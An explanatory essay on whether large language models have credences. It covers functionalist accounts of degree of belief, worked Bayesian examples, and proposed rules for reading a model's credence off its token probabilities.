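# Do language models have credences? Functional-role accounts of degrees of belief and the evidence from model probabilities

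## What is a credence, and what in a language model might be one?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 1 in rain tomorrow is certain it will rain, and someone with a credence of 0 is certain it won't. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to describe how people learn from evidence and make choices under uncertainty. Engineers who test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have adopted this vocabulary, asking how confident a model is in an answer as well as whether the answer is right. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that the engineers mostly mean this as a literal description of the model, and that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences.

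### Propositions, beliefs and credences

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. "It is raining" and "Il pleut", spoken at the same place and moment, express the same proposition. People can believe, hope or fear that a proposition is true, and philosophers call these states propositional attitudes.

Outright belief is all-or-nothing, while credences are degrees of belief and can capture differences in confidence. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. After reading about new trouble with the tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, she still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly. If we could describe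 her only as believing, disbelieving or suspending judgement, we would miss both her greater confidence in the brakes and her loss of confidence in fusion.

According to the Lockean thesis, believing something outright means having a credence in it above some threshold. Lotteries pose a problem for this view. In a fair draw with a million tickets and one winner, a person's credence that a given ticket will lose should be 0.999999, which is above any sensible threshold short of certainty. The thesis therefore implies that she believes of each ticket that it will lose, but she also believes that one will win, so her beliefs can't all be true. Her credences are still coherent, because her one-in-a-million credences that each ticket will win add up to 1.

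A credence of 0.7 is different from a belief that the chance is 0.7. Suppose someone holds a coin that lands heads with a chance of either 0.6 or 0.8, and she has no idea which. Her credence in heads should be 0.7, the average, yet she is certain that the chance of heads is not 0.7. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, adds that children can be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability, and that a person can be more or less confident of a claim about a probability. Most theorists therefore treat the number as the strength of the attitude, not as part of the proposition the attitude is about. The distinction matters for a program that produces sentences, because "The chance of rain is 70 per cent" might express a credence of 0.7 in rain, or it might repeat a forecast in which the writer has little confidence.

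One objection to credences is that people do not have numbers in their heads. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* replies that gas molecules do not have numbers attached to them either, yet a temperature scale still measures the gas, because a thing only needs enough structure for numbers to describe it. A language model does compute many numbers between 0 and 1 for every word it produces, but it is hard to find out whether any of them measures how confident the model is in a proposition.

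### Roles and realizers

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, defined a person's credence, or degree of belief, in an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. This definition is hard to apply to people whose bets vary from one occasion to the next. Titelbaum reports that philosophers now tend to treat betting as one aspect of having a credence, a functionalist view on which credences are also connected to evidence, other attitudes and many other kinds of behaviour.

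Functionalism holds that whether something is a mental state of a certain kind depends on the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not on what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism (2008) draws a comparison with mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as one. A sprung bar on a wooden board and a sheet of glue both qualify. Catching mice is the functional role, and the bar and spring, or the glue, are the realizers, the physical things that play the role. A role is multiply realizable if quite different things can play it, as hearts of very different build can all circulate blood.

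A mental state's role is more complicated than a mousetrap's because it involves other mental states. In the simplified account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety, and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing. The effects of a belief also depend on other mental states, such as desires. Someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but may leave it at home if he enjoys singing in the rain.

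Functionalists disagree about whether to identify a mental state with its functional role or with the state that realizes the role. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays the pain role in humans, realizer functionalists identify human pain with that firing, while role functionalists identify pain with the more abstract property of having some state that plays the role. In a language model, a realizer functionalist could identify a credence with a pattern of numbers inside the network, while a role functionalist would say that the network has a credence because some pattern in it plays the credence role. On either view, an investigator has to specify the role and look for something that plays it.

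Keeling and Street point out that language models can have credences only if credences are multiply realizable, since a person's credences are realized in nervous tissue and a model's would be realized in computation on chips. They also note that little else is required, so a functionalist about credences can consistently deny that computation of any kind is enough for conscious experience.

### One credence in three roles

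A credence changes with evidence, supports inferences to other propositions and weights the options in a choice. Ruth has tickets for a cricket match on Saturday. On Friday night, her credence that it will rain the next day is 0.3. In the morning she sees dark clouds, which she thinks are four times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one.

The quickest way to work out her new credence is to use odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. Her odds on rain are 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. In the odds version of Bayes' theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

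new odds on rain = 3/7 × 4 = 12/7

Odds of 12 to 7 correspond to a probability of 12/19, about 0.63. Ruth reaches that figure by conditionalizing, which means replacing her credence in rain with her earlier credence in rain given clouds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form for understanding the strength of evidence. Ruth's log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) start at −0.85, the clouds add 1.39, and she ends at 0.54. The clouds would add the same 1.39 wherever she started. If her credence had been 0.9 on Friday, the same strength of evidence would have raised it only to about 0.97, a much smaller change in probability.

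Her view of the match now has to move too. She thinks that the organisers will cancel with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. Her credence in a cancellation is the average of those two figures, weighted by her credences in rain and in no rain. On Friday night it was

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

and on Saturday morning it is

0.9 × 12/19 + 0.1 × 7/19 ≈ 0.61.

She has learned nothing directly about the organisers. The clouds are evidence about the match only because they are evidence about the weather, so the 0.9 and the 0.1 stay the same while the weights on them change. Titelbaum discusses a case with the same structure, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight. Seeing it raises his credence that the cloth is green from 0.30 to 0.70 and lowers his credence that it is violet from 0.40 to 0.05. Violet would match his couch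 and green would not, so his credence in a match drops from 0.55 to 0.175, though he has learned nothing new about the couch.

Ruth's credence in rain also affects whether she takes her umbrella. Suppose that carrying it causes her 1 unit of annoyance, getting wet causes her 2, and the umbrella keeps her dry. The expected annoyance of leaving it at home is 2 times her credence in rain, so leaving it is better if her credence is below 0.5, her decision threshold. At 0.3, the expected annoyance of leaving it is 0.6, so she would have left it. At 0.63, it is about 1.26, so she takes it.

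The threshold depends on what she minds, so nobody could infer her credence from this one choice. In a similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6 throughout. With one set of values, the threshold is 0.5, and taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. Another set ranks the outcomes in the same order but spaces them differently, which raises the threshold to two thirds and favours leaving the umbrella, 4.4 to 4. Real people follow this arithmetic only roughly, and philosophers disagree about how closely a state has to follow it to count as a credence.

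### From text to token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network converts each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's list based on the surrounding text. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), this is how the network can register that "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" refers to the class. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network computes the activations, and developers set these weights in training. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the text in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account, varies. An instance of the model consists of the weights together with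 one particular text in that window.

After the last layer the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into token probabilities, the probabilities that the model gives to each token as the next item of text:

p(k) = exp(x(k)/T) / Σ exp(x(i)/T)

Here x(k) is the score of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can change. If the only two possible tokens are "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 1, then "Yes" gets a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. The network's scores are the same in all three cases. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring token, and higher ones spread it more evenly across all tokens. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores divided by T, so at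 a temperature of 1 the difference in scores is on the same scale as the 1.39 that Ruth's clouds added.

To produce text, the software draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Given the question of who directed *Fight Club*, it may draw "David", add it to the text, and then draw "Fincher". Users can change how tokens are drawn. With top-p sampling, the software draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together pass a cut-off p, and a cut-off near 0 makes the answers almost identical every time. Keeling and Street ask how answers that depend on such settings could reveal a credence, since a credence presumably belongs to the model and doesn't depend on the user's choice of temperature. They suggest that the least distorting settings are the temperature used in training, normally 1, and sampling from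 the whole vocabulary.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers show the network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting pretrained or base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it to be helpful, honest and harmless, first on sample prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its own outputs. Token probabilities in a base model are primarily estimates of how a text continues. In a fine-tuned model they also reflect what the developers rewarded, so the two models can give different probabilities when asked the same question, even where fine-tuning taught the model no new facts about it.

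A language model trained to predict the next token might also have estimates about things other than text. For example, it might come to predict text about rain partly by estimating how likely rain is. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a model can only have estimates about text. The inference overlooks fine-tuning, which trains the model for things other than predicting the next token, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the model does. Whether any network does estimate the chance of rain in this way is a question for experiment.

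### Candidates for a model's credence

Take the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers have looked for a model's credence in such a proposition in five places:

- token probabilities: the probability of "True" as the next token after the claim and the question "True or False?";
- answer frequencies: the share of, say, 100 separate runs in which the model names Fincher;
- reported probabilities: the figure the model writes when someone asks how confident it is;
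- internal confidence states: patterns in the activations that vary with how likely the answer is to be right, or with how likely the model treats the claim as being;
- a latent degree of belief: the number that best accounts for the model's choices, which an experimenter infers as an economist might infer a gambler's confidence from his bets.

These candidates overlap. For a one-token answer sampled at temperature 1, with no restriction on which tokens can be drawn, the answer's frequency over many runs converges to its token probability, so those two candidates coincide. A reported probability is also sampled text. The model assigns some probability to "75" and some to "90", and a single report is one draw from that distribution. This is why Keeling and Street deny that one reported figure can directly show the model's credence.

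A language model's output does not directly show its internal confidence states or its latent degrees of belief. To find a confidence state, researchers usually train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether a claim is true. To infer a latent degree of belief, they need to observe many choices and make assumptions about the model's goals, because a single choice is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and goals. Some economists would look no further than the inferred number, because they regard a credence as a formal summary of someone's preferences that need not correspond to anything in the head. Keeling and Street reject this view for language models because researchers attribute credences to models in the hope of explaining what the models do, and a mere summary of choices cannot cause those choices.

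## What must a state do to count as a credence?

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly the extent to which the believer is prepared to act on it. He rejected the view that it is the strength of a feeling of conviction, because feelings are hard to put numbers on and the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling. Few people, for example, feel anything about the claim that the floor will hold them. If Ramsey was right, a language model without feelings could still have credences, provided that some state in it has the right effects.

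### Measuring belief by action

Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one of the roads is the right one. The traveller sees someone in a distant field who could tell him the way. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk to ask. Suppose that taking the right road is worth r to him, taking the wrong one is worth w, and walking d yards to ask costs him f(d). Asking guarantees the right road, so it is worth r − f(d). If he doesn't ask, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w, where p is his credence that he has the right road. At the greatest distance he would be willing to walk, the two are equal, which gives

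p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

If the right road is better than the wrong one by 10 units and he would put up with at most 3 units of walking, his credence is 0.7.

The formula works only if we already know what he wants, just as we could infer Ruth's credence in rain from whether she took her umbrella only if we knew how much she minded carrying it and getting wet.

Ramsey's solution was to measure desires first, using a proposition that the person believes to degree one half. Suppose Ruth prefers a holiday to a book and cares how a coin lands only because of what she wins. She is indifferent between a gamble that gives her the holiday on heads and the book on tails and a gamble that does the reverse. If she thought one side more likely, she would prefer the gamble that gives her the holiday on that side, so her credence in heads must be 0.5. A prize she values as much as either gamble is therefore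 halfway in value between the book and the holiday, and further gambles fill in the rest of the scale. If the book is set at 0 and the holiday at 10, and she is indifferent between a prize worth 3 and a ticket that gives her the holiday if it rains and the book if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.3.

This procedure assumes that Ruth weights outcomes by her credences. Ramsey thought that such a theory could not fit all the facts about people but was a useful approximation, especially for deliberate and professional decisions.

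### Defining credence and desire together

Ramsey's gambles measure credences and desires, but a definition has to avoid circularity, and we can't describe how either affects action without mentioning the other. David Lewis, building on Ramsey's work, found a way to define both at once. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) explains it with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, Z received the lead pipe from someone in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners understand these names without having heard them before, because X is whoever did the things that the story attributes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

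The detective could have left out the names and said that there are three people who did such and such. Philosophers call this version of a theory its Ramsey sentence. Lewis treated everyday psychology as a story of the same kind. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states interact with stimuli, behaviour and one another, and replace the mental words with variables. He had set out the general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Applied to credence and desire, a short version would be:

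There are states X and Y such that X changes with evidence, a change in X towards one proposition also changes X towards related propositions, and people tend to choose the option whose outcomes have the highest total value when each outcome is valued by Y and weighted by X.

"Credence" then names whatever fills the place of X, and "desire" whatever fills the place of Y. Neither word occurs in the sentence, so the definitions aren't circular. X is a single state that relates a person to propositions and numbers, as temperature relates objects to numbers, so we don't need a new definition for each proposition someone might believe.

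Lewis held that when mental terms are defined by their roles, either all of them refer or none do, so a model with nothing like desires would not, strictly, have credences either. An investigator therefore has to find something that plays the role of a desire, such as a tendency instilled by fine-tuning or a goal that the prompt supplies. Identifying a credence with the state that plays its role is a matter of deduction. If a credence is whatever plays a certain role, and engineers discover that a pattern of activations plays it, then that pattern is the model's credence, and there is no further question about whether it is a real one.

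### The three clauses

The role in full needs more detail than the short version gives. It has three clauses, and all of them concern the same state:

- updating: when the system receives evidence, its credence in a claim rises if the evidence is more likely given the claim than given its negation, and falls if the evidence is less likely, with stronger evidence producing a larger shift in log-odds;
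- inference: a change in the credence in one proposition causes changes in credences in other propositions that the system treats as connected with it;
- choice: the credence combines with the system's desires to produce its choices, and outcomes count for more when the system has a higher credence in them.

To count as a credence, the same state must meet every condition in the definition. Suppose that a model's token probabilities responded well to evidence, but an unrelated pattern in its activations determined its choices. Neither would be a credence under this definition, because each would meet only some of the conditions.

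### Actual people and ideal agents

An ideally rational agent satisfies these clauses exactly. Her credences obey the probability axioms, she updates them by conditionalization, and she always picks the option with the highest expected utility. People do none of this reliably, and psychologists have measured how far they fall short.

The psychologist Ward Edwards (1968) described an experiment on how people update their beliefs. One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one after drawing it. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people raise their probability that this is the mostly red bag from 0.5 to only between 0.7 and 0.8. The correct figure is 0.97, because each of the four surplus red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3.

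In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student. About 85 per cent of respondents ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". No coherent set of credences allows this, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had earlier found a similar failure in choice. They offered people 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain, or a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and 82 per cent took the certain sum. The same people then chose between a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 and a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, and 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from each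 option. Anyone who maximizes expected utility at the stated probabilities must therefore choose the option with the 2,500 prize both times or neither time.

If a state had to play the ideal role to be a credence, these results would show that hardly anyone has credences. That would be strange, since we invented the concept to describe people. Lewis avoided this conclusion by stating his platitudes as tendencies and requiring only that most of them hold. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of his earlier essay with one on which the laws of probability are a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. On this reading, someone who violates the condition is inconsistent but may still have degrees of belief.

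The actual role is not a perfect standard either. If a model had to copy human performance, one that gave the correct answer of 0.97 in the chip experiment would do worse than one that answered 0.75, which is absurd. A more sensible standard would require the pattern of updating in the ideal role but allow the kinds of departure from it that people show. Ruth's clouds should add 1.39 to an ideal agent's log-odds of rain. A model that added 0.7 would be conservative in the way people are, but one that added 0.7 on one occasion and subtracted 0.7 after a rewording that kept the meaning would not be updating on the clouds at all.

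The same reasoning applies to the other clauses. Ideally, when Ruth's credence in rain goes from 0.3 to 0.63, her credence that the organisers will cancel the match goes from 0.34 to 0.61. A system that raised it only to 0.5 would still be making the inference, but one that left it at 0.34 would not. An ideal agent with a decision threshold of 0.5 always takes the umbrella when its credence in rain is above 0.5 and never when it is below. People don't switch so abruptly, so a model could pass by taking the umbrella more often as its credence rises, as long as the frequency increases most steeply near the threshold that its goals imply. How much error is too much remains vague, for people as well as models.

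### Rivals to the functional account

Behaviourists about credence think that having credences is just having certain preferences. They rely on representation theorems, mathematical results in the tradition that Ramsey began. These theorems show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. For a behaviourist, that probability function is her credences. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, notes that philosophers have associated this view with the founders of decision theory, but doubts that Ramsey or de Finetti held it in such an extreme form.

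Behaviourists and functionalists disagree about systems that behave alike but work differently. A program could consist of an enormous table listing a sensible choice for every possible prompt, and its choices could fit a probability function perfectly. A behaviourist would have to say that this program has credences, but a functionalist would deny it, because the program has no state that changes with evidence and then weights the options.

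The usual methods of inferring credences from behaviour are also hard to apply to language models. Economists often pay people by a rule such as the Brier score. Someone who announces a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.63, she can expect about 77 cents for announcing 0.63 and only about 69 cents for announcing 0.9, and no other figure has a higher expected payment than her real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model cannot receive the payment and that there is no reason to think it would care about money if it could. The rule reveals Ruth's credence only because she wants the money, so here again behaviour depends on credence and desire together. They also thought that models had too narrow a range of behaviour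 for such methods. Developers have since built agents that run code and carry out long tasks, so there is now more behaviour to study, but to infer credences from it we still need to know what an agent is trying to achieve.

Interpretationists hold that someone has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of her would attribute to her. Donald Davidson thought that interpretation has to begin with charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters such as whether there are chairs in the room. Lewis (1974) favoured a different principle, on which we should also attribute to people the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that the crucial question for a language model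 is whether its outputs are stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. An interpretationist does not need to find any particular state inside the model, though evidence about its internals may help to choose between interpretations.

A different proposal is that a credence is an ordinary thought with a probability in its content, so that being 50 per cent confident that a package has arrived is thinking that its arrival is 50 per cent probable on the evidence. Suppose a mathematician has told Amy that her package arrived if and only if a certain theorem is true. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, because the theorem is either provable or refutable, but she can't tell which. She may reasonably be about 50 per cent confident that the package arrived, even though she knows that its probability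 on her evidence is 0 or 1. Lennertz replies that she can accept that the probability is 50 per cent, in the sense of relying on it when she acts, without believing it. Although he defends the proposal, he agrees that it succeeds only if these thoughts have the same functional role as credences.

### Eriksson and Hájek's objections

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek deny that any of the leading accounts of credence succeeds. They criticise a popular argument for probabilism, the view that a rational person's credences obey the probability axioms. The argument first says what credences are, then claims that things of that kind ought to obey the axioms. Eriksson and Hájek reject the first step, whether it defines credences as betting behaviour, as something that betting measures, or in terms of preferences and decisions.

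Betting is the easiest part of a credence's functional role to criticize. Ramsey recognized that bets measure degrees of belief inexactly, since some people dislike gambling and an extra pound is worth less to the rich than to the poor. The offer of a bet can also change the opinion it is supposed to measure. For example, a stranger who is eager to bet against rain may have seen the forecast. A functionalist can accept all of this, since betting is only one of a credence's many effects and other mental states interfere with all of them.

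Accounts based on preference face a more serious objection. Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest, but he will not bet on it because he is indifferent between all outcomes. If such a monk is possible, credences can exist without playing any part in choice, and both behaviourism and any functional account that requires credences to influence choice are wrong.

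The best reply is that the choice clause describes a disposition. A glass that no one ever drops is still fragile, and the monk's confidence would still guide him if he wanted something. However, a monk who acquired desires might change his opinions at the same time, so his later choices might not reveal his present credences. This difficulty is less serious for a language model, because an experimenter can give one copy a goal and another copy none while keeping the rest of the text the same. The copies are different instances, but the experimenter can check whether the candidate state has the same value in both. A functionalist can also point out that the monk's state satisfies the updating and inference clauses, though it is a further question whether a state that plays only part of the role is a credence.

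Preferences also don't determine which numbers represent a person's credences. Lyle Zynda (2000) observed that we can replace each credence p with 9p + 1, which turns Ruth's Friday credence of 0.3 in rain into 3.7 and her credence of 0.7 in no rain into 7.3. These numbers add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. But we predict the same choices if we change the rule for choosing so that it subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before weighting the outcomes. This is a problem for attempts to derive probabilism from preferences alone. It is less of a problem for a functional account of what credences are, because a state can be real even if different scales assign it different numbers, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. For the same reason, the activations that realize a credence in a model need not lie between 0 and 1.

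Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should take degree of belief as a primitive concept, which we don't define in other terms but use as the basis of our best theory of rational belief and decision. Their view is closer to Lewis's than it seems, because if the concept gets its content from a theory that connects it with evidence and choice, Lewis's method can turn that theory into a definition by replacing the word "credence" with a variable. A primitivist can answer that the theory describes how rational people should think, which no description of causes and effects can capture. Even then, updating, inference and choice would remain our main evidence about who has credences, though they would not define what credences are.

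### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein want criteria that engineers can apply. They look for a pattern inside the model that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and propose four conditions for calling it belief-like. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the pattern be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. For credences, this means doing well on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives the best expected result only for reporting one's real credence. They include accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. Accuracy is not enough on its own, because a probe may pick up something that merely coincides with truth in the test sentences. In their earlier work, probe accuracy fell from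 over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the sentences included negations.

Coherence requires that the pattern treat logically related sentences consistently, obey the probability axioms at least roughly, and give the same result when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. An investigator can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. As with accuracy, a pattern can meet this requirement without being the model's credences. For example, it might track what most Westerners believe.

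Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the pattern work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Use requires that the model rely on the pattern in a way appropriate to belief when it produces its output.

Use is clearly a role condition. It corresponds to the choice clause, with producing text counted as action. Coherence corresponds to only part of the inference clause, since two credences could fit together even if a change in one would not cause a change in the other.

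A state can play the role of a credence without being accurate. Someone whose newspapers have systematically deceived her still has credences, though they are badly inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, which would be closer to the updating clause, but they judged reasonableness much harder to test. They call uniformity a pragmatic condition, and it isn't part of the role either. If a model stored its confidence about cities in one pattern and its confidence about numbers in another, the two together might still play the whole role, though engineers would struggle to read them. A functionalist should therefore treat a failure of accuracy or uniformity as a practical obstacle and as possible evidence that the investigator has found the wrong pattern, but not as proof that the model lacks credences.

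None of the four conditions covers updating. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss it but leave it open, partly because philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time. They distinguish changes during training, when the weights change, from changes within a conversation, when the model takes in new text, and they hesitate to impose any constraint on changes during training. The updating clause applies most naturally within a conversation, because there a particular instance receives evidence, as Ruth did when she saw the clouds.

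### Prediction and causation

Suppose that a model's reported probabilities predict its choices. For a behaviourist or an interpretationist, that may be nearly all the evidence there could be that a state meets these clauses. A functionalist needs more, because a functional role is a pattern of causes and effects, and one thing can predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The reported probability and the choice might both be caused by some other state, or they might come from patterns that the model learned separately from its training text.

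A probe that can tell from a model's activations whether a claim is true shows that the activations carry information about its truth, but not that the model uses that information. Goldstein and Levinstein treat carrying information as one condition on mental representation and causal efficacy as another. Causal efficacy requires the model's behaviour to depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different output.

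Researchers can test this directly in a language model by changing its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researchers find the pattern that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the pattern. But an edit can also cause bad advice by damaging the network. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction, and to check that the advice changes only where the edited claim is relevant.

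If the state is a credence, we can predict the effects more exactly. Suppose researchers raise a model's confidence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63 by editing its activations. The model should now advise someone with Ruth's threshold of 0.5 to take an umbrella, but its advice to someone who finds umbrellas more of a nuisance, and has a threshold of 0.8, should stay the same. Its estimate that the organisers will cancel the match should also rise, although the researchers did not edit anything about the match. If they undo the edit and tell the model about the dark clouds instead, the same activation pattern should move in the same direction.

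## Can a credence be read off token probabilities?

Researchers who edit a model's activations to raise its confidence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63 need some way to check that it has gone up. The simplest is to ask the model whether it will rain and look up the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token. This takes a single run of the network and no assumptions about the model's goals. However, it gives the probability of a piece of text, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. The two can differ because a model can affirm the same proposition in many different words. They can also differ because a reply can be likely for reasons unrelated to its truth, as when a chatbot is most likely to begin with "Great question!" whatever the question is.

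### Three claims about a model's confidence

Keeling and Street defend three claims. The semantic claim is that researchers mean their talk of a model's confidence literally, and the metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences. The epistemic claim is that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may fail to detect them, so most published figures for model confidence could be false.

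The argument for the semantic claim is that the alternatives don't fit what researchers say. If "the model is 75 per cent confident" were shorthand for a token probability, researchers would only attribute confidence about which token comes next, but they also attribute confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If they only wanted calibrated probabilities, meaning that 80 per cent of the claims to which the model gives a probability of 0.8 are true, they wouldn't care where those probabilities came from. But Stephanie Lin and her colleagues, who worked on getting models to put their uncertainty into words, warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes little sense unless the model might have a confidence of its own that the imitation fails to express.

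Keeling and Street consider an inference to the best explanation in support of the metaphysical claim. A model can navigate a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. The best explanation may be that it has degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead be relying on statistical patterns in language. Probes that predict truth from a model's activations provide some evidence of credences, though Keeling and Street note that a probe would also succeed if the model's desires happened to be stronger for true propositions than for false ones.

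The epistemic claim is the one that matters for token probabilities. We can learn about a model's credences from its token probabilities only if someone can state a rule for inferring the credences from the probabilities.

### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives these probabilities to the possible replies:

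| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other affirmatives, such as "sure" | 0.07 |
| Negatives, such as "No" | 0.18 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

According to the simple bridge principle, the model's credence is the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55. The choice of "Yes" is arbitrary, because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well. Under this principle, a model that learned to say "sure" more often would count as less confident in every proposition, even if its opinions hadn't changed.

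The additive principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative replies, which gives a credence of 0.62. But some probability goes to replies that neither affirm nor deny. The affirmatives and negatives total only 0.80, so if we treat the negatives as the model's credence that Fincher did not direct the film, its credences in a proposition and its negation add up to less than 1. The shortfall can be much larger. If developers trained the model to begin half its replies with "Great question!", its credence under the additive principle would fall from 0.62 to 0.31.

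The normalised principle divides the affirmatives by the affirmatives and negatives together:

0.62/(0.62 + 0.18) = 0.775

This deals with "Great question!" and stray tokens such as "triangle", which express no attitude to the proposition. But it also discards "probably", which does express one. Keeling and Street argue that if we keep "Yes" because of its meaning, we can't ignore the meaning of "probably". They also see no obvious way to include it. The 0.12 measures how likely the model is to reply "probably", while the word expresses a degree of confidence, so including it would mean combining two scales.

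The omission makes little difference in this example. We could treat each reply as a report and average the confidence it expresses, counting an affirmative as 1 and a negative as 0. Letting "probably" stand for anything from 0.5 to 1 would then only move the average between 0.74 and 0.80. We would have no principled way to choose a figure within that range, because early studies cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that people attach widely varying numbers to the same hedge.

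In a worse case, a cautious model might give a probability of 0.98 to "probably", 0.0199 to "Yes" and 0.0001 to "No". The normalised principle would assign the model a credence of 0.995, even though it almost always hedges, because the principle counts only the 2 per cent of replies that are "Yes" or "No".

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, arrive at the same ratio and defend it as an account of what a language model's credence is. They call the idea behind it the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, including replies of several tokens such as "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(p). Add up the ways it might dissent in the same manner and call that total ds(p). Then

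cr(p) = as(p)/(as(p) + ds(p)).

Forcing the model to reply with "yes" or "no" would avoid the summing. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to do this because they want a definition that applies to any language model as it stands. An extra instruction changes the text the model is responding to, and a constraint on its output changes the model. For practical purposes, they suggest using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as an approximation. If "No" accounts for 0.15 of the 0.18 in the example, the approximation gives 0.55/0.70, or 0.79, which is close to 0.775.

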